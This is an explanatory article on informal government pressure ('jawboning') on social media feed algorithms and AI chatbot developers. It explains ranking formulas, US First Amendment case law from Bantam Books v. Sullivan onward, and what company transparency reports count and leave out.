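# Government pressure on feed algorithms and AI models, and the legal limits on informal coercion

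## How feeds and chatbots choose what people see, and how officials can press the companies

Jawboning is informal pressure by government officials on a private company to do something that the officials cannot, or would rather not, order by law. A president who presses manufacturers over their prices is jawboning, and so is an official who asks a social media company to make a post harder to find. Some of this pressure is lawful, and American judges have been working out the limits since 1963, when the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had pressed a distributor to stop selling books the commission disapproved of.

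The subject has grown because a few companies now decide, mostly with software, what very many people read and watch. Meta says more than 2 billion people use Facebook's feed alone. A feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform shows a user, and a recommendation system is the software that picks and orders them. AI developers, the companies that train and offer generative models, run chatbots that answer questions directly. An official who persuades or frightens one of these companies into adjusting its software can change what a whole country sees without passing a law, going to court or having any posts deleted.

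### How a feed ranks posts

Large platforms differ in detail, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* finds that nearly all of them predict how likely a user is to react to each available post and put the likeliest ones first.

A feed algorithm starts by gathering candidate posts. X's "For You" feed begins with about 1,700, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), a study of the code that X released in 2025. Facebook uses a quick first model to cut its own pool to about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

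A larger model then predicts this particular user's reactions to each candidate. It puts out a probability that she will like the post, another that she will reply, another that she will repost it, and so on; X's 2025 model produced 15 of these per post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

X (2026) gives this formula in the public notes to its code, with negative weights for blocking, muting or reporting an author. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the platform sets the weights by its own judgment of what each reaction is worth and can easily change them. X's 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In the weights it published in August 2026, X cut the value for a reply to 5.0.

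Finally, the company applies multipliers for its own reasons. A multiplier below one demotes a post, so fewer people see it, and a multiplier above one promotes it. In X's 2025 code, the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow is multiplied by 0.75 by default. A reply's score is also multiplied by 0.75, so a reply from an account the viewer does not follow ends up with 0.5625 of its original score. X's 2023 code promoted paying subscribers' posts, multiplying their scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Facebook's system also predicts whether a post is "problematic and should receive reduced distribution", in Meta's words.

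A single multiplier can make a large difference to what a user sees. Suppose a user has three candidate posts, and the platform gives a like a weight of 1, a repost 2 and a reply 5. One of the posts criticises a minister's handling of a flood, and the platform multiplies the scores of posts on that subject by 0.5.

| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
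| Criticism of the minister | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Video of a goal | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Recipe | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

The multiplier moves the flood post from first to last, so a user who looks at two posts and closes the app never sees it. Missing posts is common: Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The flood post stays on its author's profile and anyone with the link can open it, but the platform does not tell the author about the demotion. The platform could also lower the post's rank, though not as far, without any rule about floods or ministers. If it cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 2, the post would score 0.32 and fall behind the goal at 0.34, and the change would look like routine tuning.

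Demotion compounds as a post spreads, because people who never see a post cannot pass it on. In a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a 10% cut in the chance of seeing a post hardly affected its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold and confined it to its author's immediate network. The exact figures depend on the simulated network, according to the essay. Small adjustments can have very large effects, and it is hard to predict which ones will.

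### Where a company can steer a chatbot

A chatbot's answers depend on choices its developer makes at four points, not on the order of a list of posts. A change at any of the four could alter the answer someone gets when they ask how the minister handled the flood.

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text that the developer chooses. If that text includes a ministry's press releases but few of the newspapers that criticised it, the model will tend to repeat the ministry's account. Influencing a model this way is slow, because a change in the data usually has to wait for the next round of training.

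In the next stage, training feedback, people or other models rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. Whoever writes the raters' guidelines decides whether blunt criticism of a minister counts as helpful or as biased.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company that the model receives along with each user's question. An instruction to treat the government's casualty figures as authoritative would apply immediately to every user, and most would never see it.

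Many chatbots also search the web and write their answers from the pages they retrieve, so the developer's choice of sources matters as much as what the model has learned. Bekavac and Mayer describe a list of blocked web addresses in Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which the software reports to the agent as a "safety blocklist". The list includes the sites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. There is no sign that any government influenced the list, and Meta may have ordinary commercial or legal reasons for it, but the label reveals little about how the sites were chosen.

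Feeds and chatbots are also merging. Since 2026, X has ranked posts with a model adapted from Grok, the language model behind its chatbot. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, notes that preferences once written in readable code are now part of a trained model as a result. Mark Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is also working on combining language models with its recommendation systems.

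### How officials press companies

An official who wants a company to change its ranking or its chatbot can:

- ask, by sending a list of posts, citing the company's own rules or appealing to its sense of public duty
- criticise the company in public
- threaten an investigation, a lawsuit or a new regulation, sometimes by no more than a hint
- promise a benefit, such as a favourable decision on a merger
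- use the government's purchasing, since an agency that buys AI models or cloud services can attach conditions or take its business elsewhere
- influence who owns the company, as Congress did with its 2024 law against Chinese ownership of TikTok
- use formal law, through a statute, a regulation or a court order.

Officials often combine these. A polite request reads differently when the sender's agency is about to rule on the company's merger.

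When governments regulate feeds through formal law, people can at least read the rule and challenge it. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court requires recommendation systems to leave out election candidates. On August 16, 2026, the first day of the official campaign, X began filtering candidates' posts out of the "For You" feeds of people who did not follow them. The filter did not delete any posts, according to The Brazilian Report. A judge at the court defended the rule, saying that candidates could still post freely and their followers could still see the posts. The State Department's senior official for public diplomacy, Sarah B. Rogers, condemned the rule as censorship. The same rules forbid chatbots to recommend a vote, even when a user asks for a recommendation. Brazilian officials were also worried about informal pressure, specifically that Washington might use its ties with technology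 companies to tilt feeds towards the opposition candidate Flávio Bolsonaro.

Informal government pressure on companies is called jawboning, a word older than social media. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy threatened American steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold them to an agreement not to raise prices, and his critics accused him of jawboning. Lakier's *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* recounts that the legal scholar Paul Verkuil later credited this episode with bringing the word into the political vocabulary, though the word seems to go back further.

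Writers still use the term "jawboning" differently. Duffield (2022), in *Jawboning against Speech*, uses it to mean bullying, threatening and cajoling. Lakier uses it more broadly, and stresses that much informal pressure is constitutional and that some of it is good for democracy because it makes powerful media and technology companies answer to public concerns.

Companies that carry or rank other people's speech, which lawyers call intermediaries, are easier to pressure than steelmakers. Lakier explains why in *Government Platform Communication, Jawboning, and the First Amendment*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Moderated Content. A steel company loses profit when it gives in on prices, but a platform earns its money from advertising against a huge flow of posts and rarely cares about any single one, especially a controversial one that advertisers may dislike. Even a broad change may do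 little harm to a platform's business. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system, ran it on posts from the 2024 US election, and found a scoring rule that shifted exposure away from low-credibility sources with no loss of engagement. They simulated one kind of content, so the result is only a hint about what would happen if a government wanted another kind moved.

### When a company's choice becomes the government's act

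The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts apply it to every level of American government, from federal agencies to town councils, but not to private companies. If X demotes the flood post because its owner admires the minister, the author has no First Amendment claim against X. (A separate question, whether the ranking is itself constitutionally protected speech, reached the Supreme Court in 2024.) So in every American jawboning case, judges have to decide when a company's choice became the government's act.

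The legal limits depend on the difference between persuasion, coercion and significant encouragement. Persuasion is argument, criticism or information from officials that carries no threat, and it is lawful even when it is rude. Coercion is pressure that a reasonable person would understand as a threat of adverse government action. Significant encouragement means officials are so closely involved in a company's decisions that a court treats those decisions as the government's, even without a threat.

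The flood post can illustrate all of them with the same multiplier of 0.5. In the first case, the minister calls the post a disgrace in a speech and the embarrassed platform demotes it, which is persuasion. In the second, the minister's office mentions to the platform's lobbyist that a tax ruling is still open and that the post is still up, which most people would hear as a threat. In the third, nobody threatens anything, but ministry staff sit in the company's weekly meetings and choose which subjects get the multiplier, and a court may well treat the choice as the ministry's own. The table of scores is identical in each case, and the post's author did not hear the conversations that distinguish them.

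### Why ranking is harder to police than deletion

When a platform deletes a post, the author can see that it is gone and often receives a notice with a reason. But companies typically reduce a post's visibility without telling the author or the audience, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), a study of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

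Users who suspect that a platform has demoted their posts usually have little evidence. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey of users who believed that a platform had secretly reduced their reach; 44% had inferred it from a drop in engagement, and 42% had checked from a second account. A drop in engagement is weak evidence because reach varies widely even without demotion. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which the best model for predicting how often a tweet would be retweeted explained no more than half of the variation. Many users who think they have been demoted are probably wrong, and some who have been demoted may never suspect it.

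There is also no neutral order to compare a feed with. Any ranking puts someone's posts at the bottom, and a company can nearly always give a respectable reason for the weight it assigns to a particular factor.

Publishing a feed's code gives outsiders only a partial view of how it works. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's 2025 release depended on a model, a label list or a setting that X had left out. For instance, the code could use Grok to label posts as spam or low quality, but it did not define either term. Another Grok label recorded a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. They found nothing in the release that used this label for ranking, and a comment in the code describes it as a measurement only. Still, a company that already labels posts by politics could demote one side with little further work. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

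Even a publicly announced ranking rule is hard to apply and check. Prado (2026) reported in *Após deixar 1.442 candidatos fora de filtro, X é alvo de denúncia* that X's Brazilian filter missed 1,442 candidates. The campaign group Sleeping Giants complained to electoral prosecutors that X kept recommending candidates after correcting the mechanism. The complainants could check the feed against a public rule, which the target of a private request does not have.

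X went further than its rivals in August 2026. It published its ranking weights and began letting users who post regularly download a file showing any labels on their account or posts in the past month, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. An author could now discover that X had labelled the flood post. If an official had asked for the label, though, the evidence would be in private meetings, phone calls and emails, where Lakier says most jawboning takes place.

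## 1963 to 2020: courts rule against informal censorship

In the 1950s many Americans blamed rising teenage crime on comics, paperbacks and films, and officials wanted to suppress the worst of them. The First Amendment made a formal ban difficult. The Supreme Court had already held that lurid crime magazines deserved as much protection as great literature. In 1957 it ruled that obscenity deserved none, but it defined obscenity narrowly. Prosecutions were also slow. A New York police captain complained to Congress in 1952 that after he arrested a bookseller and seized the stock, he could wait months for the criminal court to finish the case.

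Police, prosecutors and special state commissions sent booksellers lists of titles they disapproved of, sometimes warning of prosecution and sometimes only asking for cooperation. Lakier recounts that nearly all the booksellers complied and that the officials hardly ever had to go to court.

### The Rhode Island commission

Rhode Island's legislature created its Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth in 1956. The governor appointed nine unpaid members to educate the public about obscene publications and to recommend prosecutions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) describes how they voted on books and magazines and wrote to the people who sold them. The commission had no power to prosecute or fine anyone, or to ban a publication. By January 1960 it had declared 106 publications "objectionable" for readers under 18. Most were issues of magazines such as *Playboy*,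 but the list also included horror comics and the novels *Peyton Place* and *The Bramble Bush*.

Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler that supplied most of the state with the paperbacks of four New York publishers, received at least 35 notices. In the first, the commission told Silverstein that the chiefs of police also had the list and that "The Attorney General will act for us in case of non-compliance." In another, it wrote that cooperation would remove the need to recommend prosecution. Soon after each notice, a police officer usually visited Silverstein to ask what he had done about it.

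Silverstein usually stopped filling orders for the listed titles, had his staff collect unsold copies from shops, and returned them to the publishers. He testified that he did so to avoid "some sort of a court action". In its 1960 report to the governor, the commission took most of the credit for the "new look" of the state's newsstands.

The publishers sued. A trial judge ordered the commission to stop after finding that its notices intimidated distributors, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court lifted the order. Its judges reasoned that the commission had no power to punish anyone, so Silverstein could have ignored every notice and had nothing to fear from a prosecution if the books were not obscene.

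The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in February 1963, with only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissenting. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, agreed that Silverstein could legally have ignored the notices, but wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The commission phrased its notices almost as orders, Silverstein reasonably took them as orders, and the books stopped circulating. Rhode Island argued that the commission merely gave legal advice, but according to the commission's minutes, one member proposed calling the police chief of Cranston to ask why *Peyton Place* was still on sale.

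In Brennan's view, the absence of prosecutions made the scheme worse. To punish a bookseller, a state has to prove at a criminal trial that the book is obscene, but the commission got books off the shelves with a vote. It gave publishers no notice or hearing and never explained what "objectionable" meant, and no judge reviewed its decisions. Adults lost access to the books too, although the commission was supposed to be protecting minors. Brennan treated this as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that officials impose on speech before any court has found the speech unlawful. American courts presume such restrictions are unconstitutional. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed books were not obscene. The justices did not need to decide which ones, because the system was bound to suppress lawful books along with any unlawful ones.

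The Court also held that the publishers could sue, even though the commission had written only to distributors. A distributor who drops a few titles rarely loses enough money to justify a lawsuit, whereas a publisher loses its investment in the book. If only the distributor could sue, Brennan wrote, violations of press freedom might too often go without a remedy.

Brennan still allowed police to talk to a distributor before a prosecution if they really meant to help him obey the law. The Authors League, a writers' organisation, had asked for a ban on any official list of disapproved books, but the Court did not adopt one. Justice Tom Clark, who agreed only with the result, complained that his colleagues had not explained what the commission could still do. Harlan thought that the commission's overbearing tone could be "cured by a word to the wise", and that a distributor who believed a book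 was lawful should be prepared to defend it in court.

### A fax on Staten Island

The Supreme Court did not decide another informal censorship case until *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. In the meantime, lower courts had to work out how far the 1963 ruling went, including whether it covered officials with no power over the business they were pressuring.

In March 2000 Kristopher Okwedy, a pastor, paid a billboard company, PNE Media, to display four translations of a biblical verse condemning homosexuality. The signs went up at two sites on Staten Island, a borough of New York City, on March 3. Five days later the borough president, Guy Molinari, faxed the company on his official letterhead. He wrote that the message conveyed intolerance that was "not welcome in our Borough". He added that PNE owned a number of billboards there and "derives substantial economic benefits from them", and asked the company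 to contact his legal counsel. PNE took the signs down the same day. It told the press that the signs broke its rule requiring advertisers to identify themselves.

A trial judge dismissed Okwedy's lawsuit because Molinari did not regulate billboards and had written only to ask for a dialogue. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, revived it in 2003 in *Okwedy v. Molinari*. "What matters is the distinction between attempts to convince and attempts to coerce," the judges wrote. They reasoned that a borough president could use his other powers against a local business, and that PNE could reasonably have taken the remark about its profits as a warning.

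The court held only that a jury could find a threat in Molinari's fax, because judges must read the facts in the plaintiff's favour when a defendant asks for a dismissal. The judges also did not test PNE's own explanation, which was at least plausible, since Molinari had pointed out that the signs did not name a sponsor.

### The sheriff and the card networks

Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, sued the classified-ads site Craigslist over its adult section and lost in 2009. In 2015 he targeted a similar site, Backpage, by writing to Visa and Mastercard instead of suing.

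Dart's letter of June 29 told the card companies to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards to buy ads on sites like Backpage. He reminded them of their duty to report suspicious transactions, cited the federal money-laundering statute and asked for the name of a contact within a week. In a memo, one of his staff had recommended such "reminders" of the companies' potential liability. The next day Dart's communications director emailed Visa about a coming press conference, where the sheriff would celebrate Visa's decision if it cut its ties and otherwise point out its "ties to sex trafficking". One Visa employee told another that the messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". Within two days of the letter both companies had cut Backpage off entirely, although adult ads were only one of its eleven categories.

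Backpage asked a federal court to stop Dart, but Judge John Tharp refused in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015). He agreed that the companies could reasonably read the letter as a threat, but he doubted that the threat had caused their decision. They might not have wanted to do business with a site like Backpage, and Visa had stated in an affidavit that it never felt threatened.

Richard Posner, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed that decision in November of the same year. Posner (2015) pointed out that the card companies had always known what Backpage advertised, and asked why they had not left years earlier if the ads offended them. He gave Visa's affidavit little weight, because an executive who gave in to a sheriff would rather claim to have acted on principle than admit to being afraid. If judges accepted that explanation, an official could coerce anyone by mixing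 threats with moral denunciation.

The card companies had little to lose by complying, like a platform asked to remove a single post. Posner noted that Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was about $135 million, while Visa and Mastercard together took in more than $22 billion. An investigation and bad publicity could have cost them far more than their share of Backpage's sales.

Dart's threat was probably empty. He had no authority to act against the card companies, and Posner thought that federal prosecutors were unlikely to charge them as Backpage's accomplices. Posner held that this was no defense. A sheriff can urge other agencies to act, and Dart had already asked the FBI and the Postal Service's inspector general to look into other ways of paying for Backpage's ads. Companies dislike such threats from a law-enforcement officer even when they suspect that nothing will come of them.

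Posner went further, saying that a judge can forbid a threat even if the company ignores it and the official gives up. He did not need this point to decide the case, since Visa and Mastercard had yielded, but it fits his view that the First Amendment forbids even an attempt at coercion. Another appeals court had said much the same in a 1980 case about a university, reasoning that it would be ironic if people who stood up to officials lost the protection they were relying on.

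The injunction barred Dart and his staff from any action, "formal or informal", to coerce or threaten financial companies into cutting off Backpage. He could still denounce the site, even in his role as sheriff.

### Intent or force

Lakier sorts the lower-court decisions into two lines, and judges in each rarely acknowledged the other. In the first line, an official broke the rule if he meant to frighten a business into suppressing speech. Judges inferred his purpose from his words, the setting and how the recipient would reasonably understand him. Judges in the second line also asked how much pressure the official applied, and dismissed the case if the business could have refused.

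Courts applied the intent test to some unusual forms of pressure. In 1968 a federal judge ruled against New York's police commissioner, who had stationed uniformed officers all day in bookshops that sold racy magazines. The officers asked for nothing and threatened nobody, but sales in some shops fell by as much as half. The judge observed that it made no sense to send officers in uniform if the police wanted to catch secret sales of illegal pornography. In 1976 a California judge ruled that Richard Wiley, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had coerced the television networks into keeping sex and violence off the air in the early evening. Wiley had raised the prospect of hearings and new licensing rules. An appeals court later set that ruling aside so that the commission could consider the matter first, and the commission cleared its former chairman.

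The force test protected officials who would probably have lost under the other test. In the 1980s, a Justice Department commission on pornography sent letters to 7-Eleven and other retailers saying that a witness had named them as distributors of pornography. It offered them a chance to reply before it published a list. Many of the retailers stopped selling *Playboy* and *Penthouse*. A federal appeals court found no violation in 1991, because the commission could not prosecute anyone and had not threatened to.

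Some judges borrowed an even more demanding standard from *Blum v. Yaretsky*, a 1982 Supreme Court decision about nursing homes in the Medicaid programme. The justices held that a state is responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or gave it "significant encouragement", the source of that phrase in today's jawboning law. A court in Washington, DC, relied on *Blum* when Mumia Abu-Jamal, a prisoner on death row, sued over National Public Radio's cancellation of his commentaries. He alleged that members of Congress had threatened the network's federal funding. The judge dismissed the case in 1997, although Senator Bob Dole had by then taken credit for the cancellation on the Senate floor. The judge reasoned that the network could have refused, because no individual member controlled NPR and Congress supplied only a small part of its budget.

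*R.C. Maxwell Co. v. New Hope* (1984) shows how the tests can give opposite answers. A borough's manager wrote to Citibank, which owned land where an advertising company had put up billboards. He suggested that the bank remove the "unsightly" signs and mentioned that the borough might otherwise have to take legal steps. Citibank hoped to develop the 150-acre site, and the manager wrote in a second letter that the borough would encourage a better use of the land and that removing the signs would be a positive step. Citibank ended the advertiser's lease, and a bank manager testified that it did so partly to stay on good terms with the council.

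The advertising company has a strong case under the intent test, because the manager wrote to get the signs removed, and the bank complied because it understood the connection between the request and the approvals it needed from the council. The case fails under the force test, because the borough sent no police officers and could threaten nothing worse than civil proceedings under a zoning ordinance it had not yet drafted. The Third Circuit appeals court applied the force test and ruled for the borough. Okwedy's lawsuit survived even though Molinari's fax was vaguer than these letters. Dart could not prosecute the card companies, so he might well have won in a court that required a credible threat of prosecution.

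Lakier prefers the intent test because a business with little at stake will give in to a threat that is far from overwhelming. That is a good reason to doubt the force test, which doesn't account for how little Citibank or Visa stood to lose by complying. But the intent test is also hard to apply. Nearly every official who complains about a company's conduct hopes the company will change it, so judges still have to decide whether the official was also making a threat, and the size of the threat is useful evidence of that. Leah Litman, who reviewed Lakier's article for Jotwell in 2026, doubts that the extent of a threat became irrelevant after *Vullo*.

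### Scholars and the case for letting officials complain

Legal scholars wrote little about informal censorship until the internet gave officials new reasons to use it. Seth Kreimer argued in 2006 that governments were recruiting private companies as "proxy censors" because online speakers and readers were hard to reach directly. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), Jack Balkin argued more broadly that older methods of control punish speakers and publishers, while newer ones work through the companies that run the digital networks. He called the government's "co-optation" of private power a hallmark of the newer methods.

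In *Against Jawboning* (2015), Bambauer argued that federal and state officials increasingly relied on jawboning to regulate online content. He classified the pressure by how strongly officials compel a company and how clearly the law authorises them to do so. He found the practice troubling by the standards of both constitutional principle and fair process. He proposed legal limits, damage to officials' reputations, more transparency, and a general understanding that jawboning is illegitimate. He thought informal pressure was less legitimate the more the Constitution restricts the government's formal power over a subject, which would make pressure over speech harder to defend than pressure over prices.

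Several judges had the opposite worry, that officials would be afraid to speak. The court that ruled for the pornography commission in 1991 wrote that officials might be "virtually immobilized" if criticising a publication violated the First Amendment. In 1999 the Second Circuit rejected a security company's claim against legislators who had urged agencies not to give it a public contract. The legislators had lobbied and criticised but had not threatened anyone, and the First Amendment protected their speech too. Daphne Keller, a scholar of internet law, argued in 2023 that voters elect politicians to advance their policies, so it would be perverse if winning office stopped politicians from arguing for those policies. Informal contact can also be useful to platforms and their users, as when an election official tells a platform that a post gives the wrong polling date.

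Posner would have agreed with most of this. The hard cases concern officials with power over the companies they criticise, because their complaints can sound like threats. Posner dealt with this by looking at the statute, the deadline and the follow-up email that Dart had added to his criticism. That approach works well against a sheriff like Dart, whose staff put their strategy in a memo, but a more careful official could leave out all three and the company could still understand the complaint as a threat.

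### What the plaintiffs could see and prove

The plaintiffs in the successful cases quickly learned of their losses. Silverstein returned unsold paperbacks to the publishers, Okwedy's signs came down within a week of going up, and Backpage's customers could no longer pay with their cards. Each plaintiff could also show that the pressure concerned its own speech. The commission's lists included a Bantam book and a Dell book, and Molinari and Dart described their targets in writing.

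Much of the evidence in these cases was in writing. Brennan quoted the notices and the commission's minutes, and Posner went through Dart's letter almost line by line. The emails to Visa were so explicit that a Visa employee warned the sheriff's office that the public could ask to see them. The police officers in the New York bookshops explained nothing, but they stood where every customer could see them.

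If the Rhode Island commission had instead telephoned the booksellers and asked them to move *Peyton Place* to the bottom shelf, Dell would have had no returned copies to count and no notice to show a judge. It might have blamed the poor sales on the book itself.

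## 2010 to 2026: what company transparency reports count and leave out

The publishers who sued the Rhode Island commission had its notices as evidence, but someone whose post a platform demotes at an official's request usually has no evidence of the request. Transparency reports, in which companies periodically publish how many government requests they received and how they answered them, are the closest thing to a public record. Google began publishing one in 2010, followed by Twitter (now X) in 2012 and later by Meta and TikTok.

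Google counts court orders, written requests from government agencies and requests from police (Google, *Government requests to remove content*). In the first half of 2013, it received 3,846 requests covering 24,737 items (Robertson, 2013, *Google releases H1 2013 government takedown transparency report*). Turkey, which was cracking down on protesters, sent 1,673 of those requests.

Google complied with 65% of court orders in the second half of 2011, but with only 47% of "more informal requests" from police and executive agencies, according to The Verge's *Google transparency report dec 2011 takedown requests*. The second figure covers only informal requests that were formal enough for Google to log.

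### Recent figures from four companies

The table covers a recent half-year for each company. The Meta figures come from *Meta's content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*, a November 2026 article by Fathima Zahra H in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer. The TikTok figures come from Techeconomy's *Every Hour in the First Half of 2025* (2026), and the X figures come from The Washington Times (2024).

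| Company | Half-year | Worldwide | Some country figures | Includes removals under the company's own rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–June 2025 | about 25,000 requests | Bangladesh 279 requests, naming 1,023 items | Yes |
| Meta | January–June 2026 | 27.1 million items restricted | Indonesia 20.6 million items, India 5.44 million, South Korea about 410,000 | No |
| TikTok | January–June 2025 | requests from 89 countries | Malaysia 5,141 requests, Romania about 3,432, China none | Yes |
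| X | January–June 2024 | complied with nearly 71% of requests | Japan 46,648 requests, Turkey just over 9,000 | Yes |

Adding these numbers up or ranking the companies by them would be a mistake, partly because a single request can name one item or thousands. The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025) shows that Bangladesh's requests to Google named nearly four items each on average. People who work with the data sometimes confuse requests with items. Voronoi (2026), a data graphics site, describes Google's 25,000 as items but compares it with 1,000 requests in 2011. The 25,000 are probably requests, since Google was already receiving demands for almost 25,000 items per half-year in 2013.

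Meta counts only the items it restricted. If it blocks one post in ten countries, it counts ten restrictions. It also leaves out advertisements and Marketplace listings, according to Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law*.

### Removals under a company's own rules

Officials often ask a platform to remove a post because it breaks the platform's rules, whether or not it breaks the law. Companies differ in whether they count these requests. Google includes requests to check a post against its own guidelines. Twitter at first left out requests that ended in removal under its terms of service but later began to include them, according to its *Providing more transparency into legal requests to remove content*. Meta still leaves such removals out of its worldwide total, which covers only posts that break a local law and are otherwise allowed on its platforms, according to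 its *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*.

Meta's *Case studies* describes an August 2026 demand from the Saudi communications regulator to restrict 183 accounts and pages, some of which carried political satire or reporting on regional conflicts. Meta removed 92 of them for breaking its own rules and blocked the other 91 inside Saudi Arabia. The regulator got everything it asked for, but only the 91 it blocked belong in Meta's total. Google's method would count this as one request for 183 items, all of them removed.

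Figures from Automattic, the company that owns Tumblr, suggest that the Saudi case is not an isolated one. In the first half of 2025, 85% of the government demands Automattic received ended in removal under its own policies, and only 4% ended in removal solely because of the demand, according to its *Government takedown demands*. If Automattic counted removals the way Meta does, it would leave out most of those that followed government demands. Automattic is much smaller than Meta and its users post different things, so the proportions at Meta could be quite different.

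The Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has raised the issue of reporting government requests made under Meta's own rules. Meta replied that its European reports already count member states' requests about posts that break either its rules or local law, and pointed to a separate report on Turkey. Those reports help readers in the countries they cover, but not readers in Saudi Arabia.

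### Automatic blocking

Software blocked nearly all the items in Meta's total. In the second half of 2025 Meta blocked over 27 million items in Indonesia, mostly for gambling, because Indonesian law required it to find and block them itself. The communications ministry had reported only about 24,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, according to Meta's *Indonesia*. Meta's worldwide total fell from over 35 million to over 27 million between the first and second halves of 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to less automatic blocking in Indonesia. The drop therefore does not show that governments had become less demanding.

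India's figures jumped for a similar reason, from 41,400 items in late 2025 to 5.44 million in the following half-year. In February 2026 India cut platforms' deadline for obeying a takedown order from 36 hours to three and required them to block identical copies of flagged posts automatically. Fathima Zahra H reports that Meta attributed most of the increase to this automatic blocking rather than to a matching rise in orders.

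These huge totals can hide the requests that matter most for public opinion. According to Meta's *India*, over 22,000 of the 41,400 items that the company restricted in India in late 2025 were AI-generated content about local politicians, restricted because of court orders that police forces submitted. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone how many were malicious fakes and how many were jokes. A similar number of political posts would now be less than half a percent of Meta's total for India.

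### Compliance rates and demotion

Before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter acted on 54% of legal demands in a half-year when it received a then-record number of them, according to South China Morning Post's *Twitter sees record number government demands remove content*. The rise to the 71% shown in the table might mean that X has become more willing to comply, but it might also reflect which countries sent the requests. X complied with 79% of requests from Japan, which sent about five times as many as Turkey.

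The rate also depends on what counts as compliance. Maynard, an analyst who publishes Google's data in searchable form, calculates a removal rate that includes content that was already gone when Google looked. X's *Information Requests* defines the company's rate as a combination of accounts withheld, posts withheld and accounts acted on under its terms of service, and does not list demotion. Yet X prefers to limit the reach of some posts instead of removing them, a policy that its *Global Transparency Report* calls "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach". If an official complained about a post and X demoted it, the request would apparently count as refused.

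### Checking the reports against other records

Government counts can serve as a rough check on company reports. Focus Gaming News' *Illegal online gambling content accounts for majority of Malaysia's online takedown requests* quotes a Malaysian minister as saying that the communications regulator made 293,057 requests about gambling posts in 2025, 62% of the total. That implies about 470,000 requests to all platforms that year. TikTok reported receiving 5,141 requests from Malaysia in the first half.

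The gap may have causes other than undercounting by TikTok. Most of the gambling posts may have been on other platforms, and the regulator may count each post as a request while companies count each letter. To check this properly, governments would need to publish their requests by platform, in the same units the companies use.

The European Union has tried to make platforms count in the same units by law. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish standard reports, including the number of orders they receive from national authorities. These figures still do not match the companies' voluntary ones. Google warns in its *EU DSA Report* that the two are "not necessarily directly comparable" because the methods differ.

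Under the same law, platforms must give users a reason when they restrict a post, including by demoting it, and send a copy to the European Commission's public database. The Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) reproduces one entry, for a removal by TikTok in May 2026. The entry lists TikTok's terms and conditions as the ground for removal and harassment and bullying as the rule applied. TikTok explains that it acted on "a report alleging a violation of our Community Guidelines", but doesn't identify who sent the report, which could have come from a private individual or a government body.

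The database is a poor tool for counting official orders because the Act exempts platforms from filing these statements when they restrict a post on an authority's formal order. Companies give totals for orders in their periodic reports. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), for example, reports a "significant increase" in orders in the first half of 2025, with a particularly high number from Romania. A Romanian court had annulled the country's presidential election in December 2024 amid concerns about an influence campaign on TikTok.

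Entries in the database also concern particular posts or accounts. A platform should file an entry if it demotes the post about the minister's handling of the flood. It has nothing to file if the post sinks because the platform lowered the weight of replies for everyone, since that is not a decision about the post.

The platforms' filings are not always reliable. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined the 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023, and compared them with the companies' own reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent and that X's data was the most inconsistent.

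### What AI developers disclose

Governments sometimes ask AI developers what a user typed into a chatbot, and sometimes ask them to change the chatbot's answers. The first kind of request matters for privacy, and companies have published figures on it for years. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* gives the number of requests from each country and the share Meta complied with. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published counts of such requests.

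Those counts don't show whether an official asked a company to change what its model says. Suppose a ministry asks a developer to stop its chatbot from describing the flood response as slow, and the developer adds that instruction to the system prompt. The user-data count would leave out this request because the ministry didn't ask for anyone's data. Meta's count of restricted content covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so it leaves out answers from its AI models.

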